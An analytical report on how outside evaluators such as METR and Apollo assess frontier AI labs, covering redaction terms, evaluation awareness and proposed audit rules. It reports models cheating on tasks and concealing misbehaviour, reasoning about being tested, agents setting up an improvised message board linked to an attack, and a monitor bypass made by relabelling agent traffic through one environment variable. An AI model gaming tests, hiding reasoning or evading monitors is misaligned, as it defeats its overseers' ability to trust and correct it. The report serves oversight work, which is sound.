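In a footnote to its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR disclosed an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post for confidential material, but that METR would not need the company's approval for its conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or soften its tone after the review. But it warned readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and told them not to mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight".

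METR also disclosed how uncertain its measurements were. It had tried to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures gave about 11 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three estimates and said it considered none of them robust.

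METR was also reassured that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use had found incidents of misbehaviour and that OpenAI had shared them. When METR published this on 26 June, OpenAI's agents had been trading messages on their improvised board for six weeks. METR wasn't exactly wrong, because its remark was about internal deployment and the monitoring gap behind the Hugging Face attack was in evaluations. But it was judging OpenAI's vigilance from incidents that OpenAI had noticed and chosen to share. METR did recognise a closely related limit, writing that ordinary pre-release testing couldn't confirm that models weren't simply getting better at evading monitors, because confirming this "requires deep access to internal systems".

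### Apollo's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

Apollo Research tested the same model, but most of what the public knows about the results comes from OpenAI. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 9 July 2026) summarises them in a few paragraphs. *A Science of Scheming*, a web page listing Apollo's past evaluations, gives the result in one sentence. As of 6 December 2026, Apollo was not known to have published a longer report.

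Apollo looked for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex and some pre-release checkpoints. It found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than these models. It also tested for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly to hide an ability. The model's accuracy did not drop when Apollo gave it a reason to answer questions incorrectly.

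Neither account specifies how long Apollo had, how many tests it ran, or whether OpenAI reviewed or cut its findings. A review would have been normal under OpenAI's published terms. The lack of detail about Apollo's access is more serious. In the same system card, OpenAI reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and warns that comparisons with older models are uncertain because the institute could read the full chain of thought only for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI includes no equivalent note about Apollo's access, although Apollo's comparison also depends on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

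METR's own post is public, so readers can see what a company's summary can leave out. OpenAI fairly reports that METR distrusted its own measurement, but omits the three estimates, METR's observation that the model concealed misbehaviour, and the warning about OpenAI's legal rights. It also adds its own, kinder explanation for the cheating, that the model may have become more persistent and better at following instructions. OpenAI's summary of Apollo's work may omit nothing important, but readers can't compare it with Apollo's own version.

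Another weakness of the finding is that it is relative. Apollo reached a similar conclusion in April when it compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and in March it had found GPT-5.4 comparable to its predecessors. Such comparisons could miss a series of increases that are each too small to look substantial. If risk rose by 10% at each of the five steps from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be 61% higher at the end. Apollo's earlier summaries were more absolute. In December 2025, it judged GPT-5.2 unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming, a judgment that doesn't depend on the previous model having been safe.

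### Awareness of being tested

The most important numbers in OpenAI's summary show how often the model mentioned that it was being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment evaluation in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. OpenAI rightly cautions that the model may be less aware that it is being tested, or it may be equally aware and mention it less. The first would be good news, since a model that doesn't recognise a test has no reason to change its behaviour for it.

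Suppose, as an invented example, that an evaluator runs 1,000 tests and sees no scheming, and that the model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If the model recognised only the 160 tests in which it said so, the other 840 are informative, and the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model schemes in fewer than about 0.4% of similar situations. If it also recognised 740 others without saying so, only 100 tests are informative and the limit rises to 3%. The evaluator would see the same results in both cases. If the model said it recognised 43% of the tests, which was GPT-5.5's rate, and recognised no others, the limit would be about 0.5%, so the fall from 43% to 16% makes little difference by itself. Unstated recognition matters much more, and Apollo's percentages don't measure it.

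Other results in the system card are mixed. OpenAI's researchers looked for "metagaming", a broader habit in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. They found slightly more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5 on a set of evaluation tasks, so the model had not generally stopped thinking about tests. It also had a little more control over its written reasoning. When told to write chains of thought of about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in a particular way, it succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. However, the UK institute found that the model could not yet reliably sustain subtle hidden reasoning without being detected.

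These results make large-scale deliberate concealment unlikely, but a model can leave a thought unwritten without trying to conceal it, so it is safest to treat the 16% as a minimum.

The model was also often wrong about what the tests were for. In one of Apollo's sandbagging assessments, it completely misunderstood the purpose in about 70% of samples. That might make a clean result more believable, because a model that thinks the test measures its arithmetic won't be trying to hide a scheme. It could also make an alarming result less believable because, as OpenAI points out, a model may act carelessly if it thinks nothing in its environment is real.

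Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Apollo's figure complicates METR's more hopeful view of the same model. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, reasoning that OpenAI would probably also catch worse tendencies. That comfort depends on the model still writing down what it is thinking. METR made a similar point when it said it might worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour.

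One response is to study real work instead of tests. OpenAI found almost no metagaming when it had GPT-5.6 Sol write the next reply in real past conversations, which is much closer to ordinary use. This makes the records of internal use that Apollo wants especially valuable, so the dispute over access concerns more than how many models Apollo gets to see.

An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and lists its key finding as having "declined to provide any formal assessment". Apollo's list gives no reason, but readers can still tell that they shouldn't count the model as cleared. In May, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. Both disclosures are useful, and Apollo could make similar ones at OpenAI if it found that evaluation awareness or missing records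 prevented it from reaching a conclusion.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026, after an exercise that ran from February to March and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), all four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used the models themselves. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment without people knowing.

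The company review worked differently from the one Apollo faces. In posts reproduced by backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR explained that it had written a private report for each company, which then had to approve any non-public evidence before METR could publish it. The companies had no editorial control over the public report, so METR could publish its own conclusions.

Under OpenAI's redaction rule for Apollo, by contrast, evidence stays in the report unless the company asks for its removal. Readers may notice a redaction because it can leave a visible gap, but they can't tell that evidence was left out for lack of approval unless the evaluator mentions it. Under an approval rule, a company could also approve the facts that made it look careful and say nothing about the rest, without having to ask for a cut.

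METR expressed much of its uncertainty in the wording of its conclusion. It used the word "plausibly" and referred to having the ability and motive to do something, which doesn't establish that it was done. The conclusion also concerns "AI companies" in general, so readers can't tell whether one of the four was much better protected than the others. This may make a shared report easier for companies to accept, because none of them is singled out as the only one with a problem.

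Some of the evidence in the Frontier Risk Report pilot probably came from the companies' own answers to a questionnaire. METR received OpenAI's updated answers to the "key claims" in that questionnaire for its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June. A questionnaire lets an evaluator compare four companies efficiently, but an evaluator that can't search the underlying records has to trust the companies' answers. The pilots at OpenAI should improve on this, at least where OpenAI shares the records.

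METR published the report about seven weeks after the exercise ended. By 19 May, the agents' message board at OpenAI was a week old. The report did not cover those agents, and METR could not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face in any detail, but it was warning about the right kind of danger.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most detailed account of its own limits came from its work at Anthropic, where it studied whether the company was improving its models faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

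That is roughly 28 person-weeks of work. Apollo's six people will put in about 100 person-weeks if they work full-time for four months, so their main shortage at OpenAI is likely to be access rather than labour.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

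There was a lot METR couldn't establish. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the speed-up might be limited to tasks a computer can grade and not extend to "messy" ones. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent change look bigger. METR's own team disagreed on some points. METR described its access to internal data as unprecedented, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

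Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. At the top of the report, METR disclosed that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to remove confidential information that, according to Anthropic, could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that this table and notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

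The disclosure is good, but the situation it describes is fairly bad because readers still can't check whether the missing evidence supports METR's estimate. Using only the published analyses, a sceptic could pick the low end of the range and argue that Anthropic had barely sped up. METR may have had excellent reasons to reject that reading, but it admits that much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who trusts METR completely should still be quite uncertain.

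The result also doesn't quite match what Anthropic had promised. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access and that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". METR did share its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. The announcement did say, though, that Anthropic couldn't make some information public, such as information about computing power and training.

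METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed low catastrophic risks, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". From this finding, which an outsider could not have made, readers can learn in which direction the public version is misleading without seeing the private one.

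Anthropic's terms for METR had been changing for some time. In October 2025, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of its report, and METR marked which of its conclusions depended on non-public evidence. In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought the company had read too much into a staff survey. The review also included a section on redaction decisions.

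A later review could still come under a stricter contract. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed on 20 October that Anthropic could veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new access arrangements, and they based it only on the company's internal report. Two METR publications about the same risk report, 16 days apart, therefore had quite different legal protection, which readers could learn only from the notes at the top.

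### What is new in OpenAI's pilots

Much of what Apollo calls meta-transparency existed before November 2026, mainly in METR's work with Anthropic. The table separates the older practices from those that seem to have begun with OpenAI's pilots.

| Practice | Before the pilots | In the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the company's power over the text | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Apollo and Transluce have summarised their terms |
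| Saying whether conclusions depend on hidden evidence | METR on Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Apollo and Transluce may explain the effect of restrictions |
| Listing the important evidence withheld | METR at Anthropic, published 5 November 2026 | Apollo's terms seem to allow it, but nobody has promised it |
| Protecting unfavourable conclusions | An informal understanding between METR and OpenAI, June 2026 | A stated limit on OpenAI's redaction requests to Apollo |
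| Reporting refused requests for access | No earlier example known | Transluce has promised to do it |
| Reporting refused attestations | No earlier example known | Apollo has the right to do it |

For OpenAI, the biggest change is probably the limit on redacting unfavourable findings. In June, METR had to rely on an informal understanding that a new executive or a cautious lawyer could have ignored. Apollo has a stated term, although the words "simply because" leave OpenAI some room to redact. Apollo and Transluce have also disclosed much about their agreements, whereas OpenAI's older contracts treated their terms as confidential.

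Transluce's promise to report refused requests addresses a gap in earlier evaluators' reports, which usually listed only what the evaluators had received. In its June post, for example, METR listed two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the raw chain of thought, among other things. A reader can't tell from such a list whether METR also asked for the training data and OpenAI refused.

Apollo's right to report refused attestations is also new, but it makes up for a restriction that METR doesn't seem to have faced at Anthropic. METR published what Anthropic's researchers had told it about "signs of life", meaning early indications that AI might soon make major contributions to model training by itself. METR didn't mention needing Anthropic to attest to this, whereas OpenAI might have to attest to a similar remark if Apollo heard one.

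METR's table of missing evidence is the older practice most worth copying. Apollo could add one to each of its two reports, listing each important piece of evidence that OpenAI had removed and the conclusion it supported. METR produced its table after Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that such a table can't be written safely.

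## Proposed and enacted rules for evaluators' reports

No law required METR to publish its table of missing evidence at Anthropic, and another company might not allow one. In September 2026, four organisations proposed rules for embedded evaluations, including what evaluators should publish. The first was the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories. GovAI followed with a paper on 21 September, OpenAI with principles for outside assessors on 22 September, and Apollo with its own principles on 30 September.

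The Forum already had a general standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, which the signatories cite as one example of how to codify such conditions. Its early adopters included METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

The proposals have a lot in common, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a small field produced most of them. Two of GovAI's authors and the chief executive of Transluce also signed the Forum's letter. Evaluators would also benefit from rules that gave them more access and work, though few people know better which restrictions hinder evaluations.

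### How much to publish

GovAI describes four publication options for a company and its evaluators: disclose nothing, announce only that an assessment took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report.

A reluctant company may be more willing to give evaluators access if their findings stay secret, since it can fix any problems in private. But outsiders wouldn't know about the problems, so they couldn't press the company to fix them. Announcing the assessment without its findings could be worse, because the company could treat the announcement as an endorsement even if the evaluators had found its monitors useless. GovAI warns that this could create a "false sense of security".

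A summary would give the main findings, the evaluators' access, the limits of their work and their recommendations. It takes less time to write and check for secrets than a full report, but the evaluators and the company may disagree about what belongs in it. In GovAI's example, the company might want to leave out a near miss because it did no damage, even though it revealed an important weakness.

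GovAI recommends the detailed report, which would add the methods, the evidence for each finding and any open questions. The company would then publish a response listing the recommendations it will follow, the date for each, and its reasons for rejecting the others. Neither Apollo nor Transluce mentions such a response in its summary of its terms. A published response would be useful because findings do little good if OpenAI quietly ignores them.

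GovAI also discusses an exit clause, which would let a company block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the assessment had happened. The clause might attract companies that would otherwise refuse, but they could use it to hide the worst results. GovAI concludes that companies should guarantee they can't block publication.

The Forum's signatories likewise want companies to allow the public release of "findings and evidence". They also want evaluators to disclose their methods, the nature of their access and the broader terms of the work.

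OpenAI's September principles assume that assessors will publish after the company has had time to fix what they found. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), from May, gives more detail on what a report should contain. It recommends that evaluators state the claim they tested, the exact system, the budget and the methods they used to draw out the behaviour, and explain how they checked for distortions such as cheating or evaluation awareness. These recommendations are "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", so the playbook doesn't limit redactions. A footnote says the playbook is not meant to settle how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment or a model's propensities, which are the claims Apollo is assessing.

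One of the playbook's examples could still help Apollo. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, the model answered correctly even though it had an incentive not to. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% when Apollo removed the incentive. OpenAI wrote that this finding complicated the sandbagging result but gave readers "more signal". If OpenAI asked Apollo to cut a similar figure from its pilot reports, Apollo could fairly cite this example and ask why OpenAI's position had changed.

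### What a company may redact

The AI Evaluator Forum has the strictest rule on redaction. A company would have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. GovAI would give the company a "narrowly defined" right to redact sensitive information, but evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions. Constantin reports that OpenAI's September principles let companies request redactions.

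GovAI notes that its limits on redaction resemble Amodei's. He would let a company remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding "simply because" it is unfavourable. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI uses almost the same words. Amodei, who runs OpenAI's closest rival, and GovAI, an independent research organisation, had both used this wording two months earlier, so OpenAI did not invent the loophole in "simply".

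The Forum's list of permitted reasons seems better than a rule that bans only one bad motive. Such a rule leaves evaluators to guess at a company's motives, whereas the list forces the company to name a reason. OpenAI could still cite "intellectual property", which covers a great deal at a company that depends on trade secrets, but evaluators could at least dispute that reason.

The signatories don't say how many days a company should have for redactions. That deadline wouldn't be enough by itself, because the time OpenAI wants for fixing problems could still delay a report.

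Recent practice has been looser than these proposals. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI in July and August. According to GovAI, OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. METR's Frontier Risk Report, one of the Forum's examples of early adoption of AEF-1, left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Evidently, adopting AEF-1 doesn't ensure that readers can see every omission, so Transluce's use of the standard to document its own pilot won't ensure this by itself.

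### Testing a developer's claims

Apollo Research proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify each of a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. It presents this as a minimal starting point and says many of the principles it proposes build on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

The method replaces a vague question, such as whether a company is careful, with narrower ones that can be answered with evidence. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply it to the monitors that watch a company's internal agents. Three of their six claims are that monitors run everywhere the company uses its models internally, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that the monitors are themselves trusted. The third matters because developers often build monitors from their own models. If any of these claims is false,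 the other two are worth much less. For example, even a monitor that detects every rogue agent it observes doesn't help where the company uses its models without monitoring.

METR had already found a counterexample to the first kind of claim at Anthropic. GovAI reports that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. The system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. An agent could relabel its traffic and avoid the monitors by changing a single environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it runs). METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. One unmonitored route is enough to refute a claim that monitors cover all internal use.

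A public report has to let readers follow the evaluators' steps. For each claim, it must give at least the exact wording, the models and dates covered, the evidence the evaluators examined and a separate verdict, even if that verdict is inconclusive. Apollo has promised most of this for the pilot, including a list of the questions it could not assess.

According to Constantin, OpenAI wrote in September that a developer should state the risks and conditions a safety claim applies to, its assumptions, and its limits. The four claims OpenAI published in November fall short of this standard, though the unpublished agreement may be more precise.

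Another drawback of testing claims is that evaluators tend to focus on what the claims cover, and the people who write them can cover only the dangers they have thought of. Probably no one would have written a claim about an improvised message board before OpenAI's agents made one. GovAI wants embedded evaluators to search more widely in future so that they find more "unknown unknowns", and OpenAI says assessors should be able to identify risks it may have missed. METR's search through one training run is closer to this broader approach. The two approaches also complement each other, since evaluators can turn an unexpected discovery into a claim to test next time.

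### Who hears about a serious finding

GovAI again sets out four options for raising serious problems that are too urgent to leave for a public report. Evaluators could have no formal route, or they could take the problem to a senior employee responsible for safety, to the board or another oversight body, or to a government.

METR's report on its March pilot describes no formal route for escalating concerns, and the pilot seems to have gone well without one. METR identified a bug that had left some of Anthropic's agents' calls unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. But a company has good reason to fix a bug. If the remedy were to delay a model by two months, the same company might argue for weeks, and evaluators would have nobody more senior to turn to.

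GovAI recommends that evaluators escalate problems in steps. A named employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Evaluators would turn to a government only in exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety. GovAI accepts that this last step may be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary, because companies may not want to invite evaluators who could report them to a regulator.

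The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want evaluators to have "prompt and unfiltered communication" with the board and other oversight bodies, without having to go through an executive first. This rule is better if the executive is also responsible for a launch date and has a reason to play down the finding. Transluce has a weaker form of this access. It can approach the committee directly if going through OpenAI's staff proves insufficient.

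Both proposals would also protect evaluators from retaliation. GovAI suggests a "safe harbor", a promise by the company not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope, and would preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights. The Forum's signatories add that evaluators need reliable funding even when their findings are unflattering.

### Why GovAI wants evaluators to stay

GovAI's most demanding recommendation is that embedded assessments be continuous. AI companies constantly start using new models, give their agents more tools and change their monitors, and any of these changes can make last month's findings out of date. Evaluators who stay at the company can examine changes as they happen and check that earlier fixes still work. They also don't have to renegotiate access and relearn the company's systems for each visit.

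The investigation at OpenAI shows the drawbacks of short visits. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because they needed to clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. Even then, they could not query the model or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to delegate substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

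Evaluators who work inside a company for years may grow too friendly with it, so GovAI suggests that colleagues who aren't embedded there periodically review their findings. It also points to industries that accept this risk. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and the main regulator of national banks keeps examiners on site at those with assets above $500 billion. However, the comparison makes voluntary evaluation look stronger than it is, because a nuclear plant's operator can't end an inspector's access if it dislikes the findings.

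GovAI wants detailed reports at least once a quarter so that outsiders can regularly check the findings and the evidence. But the Hugging Face incident took about ten weeks, from the agents' message board to OpenAI's disclosure, and could have fallen entirely between two quarterly reports. Evaluators would have had to be present throughout to catch it in time. GovAI also wants serious incidents to trigger a targeted investigation without waiting for the next report.

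### How Apollo's pilot compares

The table compares the public terms of Apollo's pilot, mostly as Mowshowitz quotes them, with the main requirements of the four proposals. For the Forum, it uses the September letter, which deals specifically with embedded evaluators, instead of the more general AEF-1. "Unknown" means no public statement known on 6 December 2026 settled the question.

| Requirement | Proposed by | Terms of the pilot | Result |
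|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting on specific safety claims | Apollo Research | Two reports on four claims | Met |
| Findings that carry weight in development decisions | Apollo Research | No commitment known | Unknown |
| Claims that name their conditions, assumptions and limits | OpenAI | Specific claims, but no conditions in the public wording | Partly met |
| Time to fix findings before publication | OpenAI | A disclosure period of unknown length | Met |
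| Publication of methods, findings and evidence | GovAI, AI Evaluator Forum | Methods and conclusions; OpenAI may request removal of the evidence | Partly met |
| Detailed reports at least quarterly | GovAI | Two reports from four months, with no dates | Unknown |
| Continuous assessment | GovAI | A fixed four months | Not met |
| Editorial control for evaluators | GovAI, AI Evaluator Forum | Not stated for Apollo | Unknown |
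| No redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable | GovAI | The same rule | Met |
| Redaction only to protect listed critical interests | AI Evaluator Forum | Any confidential information | Not met |
| A time limit on redaction | AI Evaluator Forum | None stated | Unknown |
| A statement of whether redactions affect conclusions | GovAI | Apollo may explain their effect | Met |
| Disclosure of access and terms | AI Evaluator Forum | Apollo may explain them, but the agreement is unpublished | Partly met |
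| Access like that of comparable senior staff | GovAI, AI Evaluator Forum | Selected models, records and people | Not met |
| Candid conversations with relevant staff | AI Evaluator Forum | Approved staff only, with limits on publication | Partly met |
| A route to the board or an oversight body | GovAI, AI Evaluator Forum | Known for Transluce, not for Apollo | Unknown |
| A public response from the company | GovAI | Not mentioned | Unknown |
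| Protection from retaliation | GovAI, AI Evaluator Forum | Not mentioned | Unknown |
| No payment that depends on the findings | GovAI, AI Evaluator Forum | Apollo's general policy rules it out | Met |

The pilot does fairly well on honesty about its limits but badly on access. It also misses the standard for continuous assessment, but this is forgivable in a first attempt, and GovAI itself accepts shorter reviews as a stopgap. GovAI would prefer their length to be flexible, however, because evaluators with a hard deadline may drop an unexpected lead to finish the planned work.

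In another of the Forum's conditions, the signatories ask for several evaluators with different kinds of expertise. OpenAI chose four, so its programme as a whole does better on this condition than Apollo's pilot could alone.

OpenAI and Apollo could answer most of the open questions by publishing a redacted version of their agreement, and some of the answers might be reassuring.

### The Illinois audit law

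None of these proposals is binding, but Illinois enacted a law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

GovAI quotes the two most relevant provisions. Section 10(a)(5) requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks. Section 10(d) requires them to hire an outside auditor every year to independently check whether they have complied with Section 10.

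The framework is therefore public, but the audit may not be, because section 10(d) requires developers to hire an auditor, which doesn't by itself make the auditor's report public. Neither provision specifies whether developers must publish the audit, or at least a summary, or what they may redact from it, and how much outsiders learn will depend on those rules.

Like the Forum's rule, California's SB 53 lists the permitted reasons for redaction. The law makes developers publish certain documents but lets them redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. "Trade secrets" would probably still cover the design of a grader, but the company would have to explain the redaction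 instead of leaving that to the evaluator.

SB 53 also requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers can therefore report regularly to the government without reporting regularly to the public.

An Illinois audit also differs from Apollo's evaluation because it checks whether a developer complied with the law. If a developer's framework described monitors for its internal agents, an auditor might confirm that the monitors existed and were running, but an evaluator would have to find out whether they could catch a model that was hiding its reasoning. A developer with a weak framework might even pass the audit more easily than one that had committed to more.

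Timing is another limit, because the first audits will come at least nine months after Apollo's pilot is likely to end, and later ones will come only once a year. By GovAI's reasoning, an annual audit could describe systems the company had already replaced.

### Voluntary terms and legal duties

Voluntary agreements are faster than legislation. OpenAI signed with four evaluators about nine weeks after Altman's pledge, whereas the first audits under Illinois's law will come well over a year after its enactment. Contracts are also easier to change than laws, which matters because nobody yet knows which records or tests reveal most about subversion. A legislature that guessed wrong could make companies spend years on the wrong audit. Few governments have enough experts to run such evaluations themselves. Companies may also be more open with evaluators they have chosen than with inspectors whose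 reports could lead to a fine.

The main argument for legally requiring large developers to host evaluators is that voluntary evaluation puts the companies that accept it at a disadvantage. They risk an evaluator uncovering something embarrassing and its report ending up in court, while companies that refuse evaluators avoid both risks. GovAI gives the example of Capital One, which a federal court ordered to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. GovAI worries that such risks could discourage developers from taking part or from giving evaluators deep access. A requirement that covered every large developer would remove the advantage of refusing.

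When reviews are voluntary, companies can also choose their timing, and GovAI points out that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. If so, the published reports would make the industry look safer than it is, even if every report were accurate. A fixed schedule set by law would prevent this bias.

*The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), written by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer in that role, calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on models' capabilities and promises support for state laws until Congress acts. This position is compatible with the company's reported resistance to publicly led oversight, because a law can require companies to hire private auditors, as the Illinois law does, without letting a government agency test the models. OpenAI would then have to hire an auditor, but could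 keep much of its power to choose which one and negotiate the terms.

Requiring evaluations by law wouldn't necessarily produce better reports. If a law required OpenAI to hire Apollo every year but let OpenAI redact anything confidential, readers would learn no more from each report than they will from the pilot. The AI Evaluator Forum wants authorities and companies to standardise, codify and enforce the conditions of an evaluation, which would go further than requiring one.

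Legislators don't need to be experts in reinforcement learning to set a deadline for redactions, list the permitted reasons for them, protect evaluators from lawsuits, or give evaluators somewhere to appeal when a company refuses them a record. Apollo's known terms are weak or missing on all of these points. Evaluators are better placed to choose the models, training tasks and tests, and those choices will probably change too quickly to put in a statute.

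## How an outsider can judge a restricted report

Until a law settles these terms, readers will have to decide how far to trust what evaluators publish. A report can have excellent evidence for one conclusion and almost none for another, so it is best to judge each one separately.

### Five questions to ask

For each conclusion, a reader should look for answers to these questions:

1. What did the evaluators examine?
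2. What did they ask for and not get?
3. What evidence did they remove at the company's request?
4. Who chose the sample?
5. Do they say whether the conclusion would survive the missing material?

Take this invented passage about internal use:

> We found no attempts at subversion during internal use. We read 40,000 agent sessions from October and November, which OpenAI selected. We asked for sessions from September, and OpenAI declined. We flagged 12 sessions as possible attempts and later judged them harmless. At OpenAI's request, we removed our description of those 12.

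The passage doesn't give the total number of sessions, so readers can't tell what share Apollo's forty thousand represents. If the agents ran eight million sessions in those two months, Apollo read one in 200. The passage also doesn't name the models that ran them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a developer may have commercial reasons to be vague about versions, and could swap one version for another between the test and the release. It suggests giving each version an arbitrary ID, which would let readers match a report to a product without learning how the model works.

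Because OpenAI refused to share the September sessions, the conclusion covers only October and November. The refusal isn't evidence that anything went wrong in September, though knowing the reason would help. GovAI thinks a developer should give evaluators whatever they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it should tell them the reason. If the September sessions contained a customer's private data, for instance, most readers would accept that as a reason.

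The 12 missing descriptions are especially important because they cover the sessions that came closest to subversion. Apollo has read them, so it could say whether its conclusion depends on them, but the passage leaves this out. Apollo couldn't do this for the September sessions, because it never saw them. Evaluators can vouch for evidence they had to remove from a report, but readers have reason to distrust any assurance that also seems to cover evidence the evaluators never received.

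The most serious weakness is that OpenAI selected the sessions. If Apollo had drawn 400 at random and found no attempts, it could be 95% confident that attempts occur in fewer than about one session in 130. Forty thousand sessions that OpenAI chose don't support any such limit, because nobody outside the company knows how it chose them. Random sampling needn't expose much sensitive data. GovAI suggests it for training environments, citing Apollo's view that such data is sensitive mainly when a company shares it in bulk.

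A company that knows when an inspection is coming can hide or temporarily fix problems first, so inspectors of nuclear material, drug factories and British restaurants often arrive unannounced. Apollo's team will be on site for months, which makes that harder to sustain, but OpenAI still controls when the team receives each set of records.

Finally, a conclusion deserves more trust when different kinds of evidence agree. If OpenAI's documents state that a monitor covers every agent, the engineers who run it confirm this, and Apollo's own test agent can't avoid being monitored, the evidence for full coverage is much stronger than if Apollo had only read the documents.

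### How much a clean report should reassure

An example with invented numbers shows why scope matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI has a serious problem with subversion. Suppose also that Apollo, with full access, would detect such a problem 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm.

Among 1,000 hypothetical companies in this position, 200 have the problem. Apollo catches 160 of them and gives the other 40 clean reports. The 800 healthy companies also get clean reports. So 40 of the 840 clean reports are wrong, and a clean report lowers the chance of a problem from 20% to about 5%.

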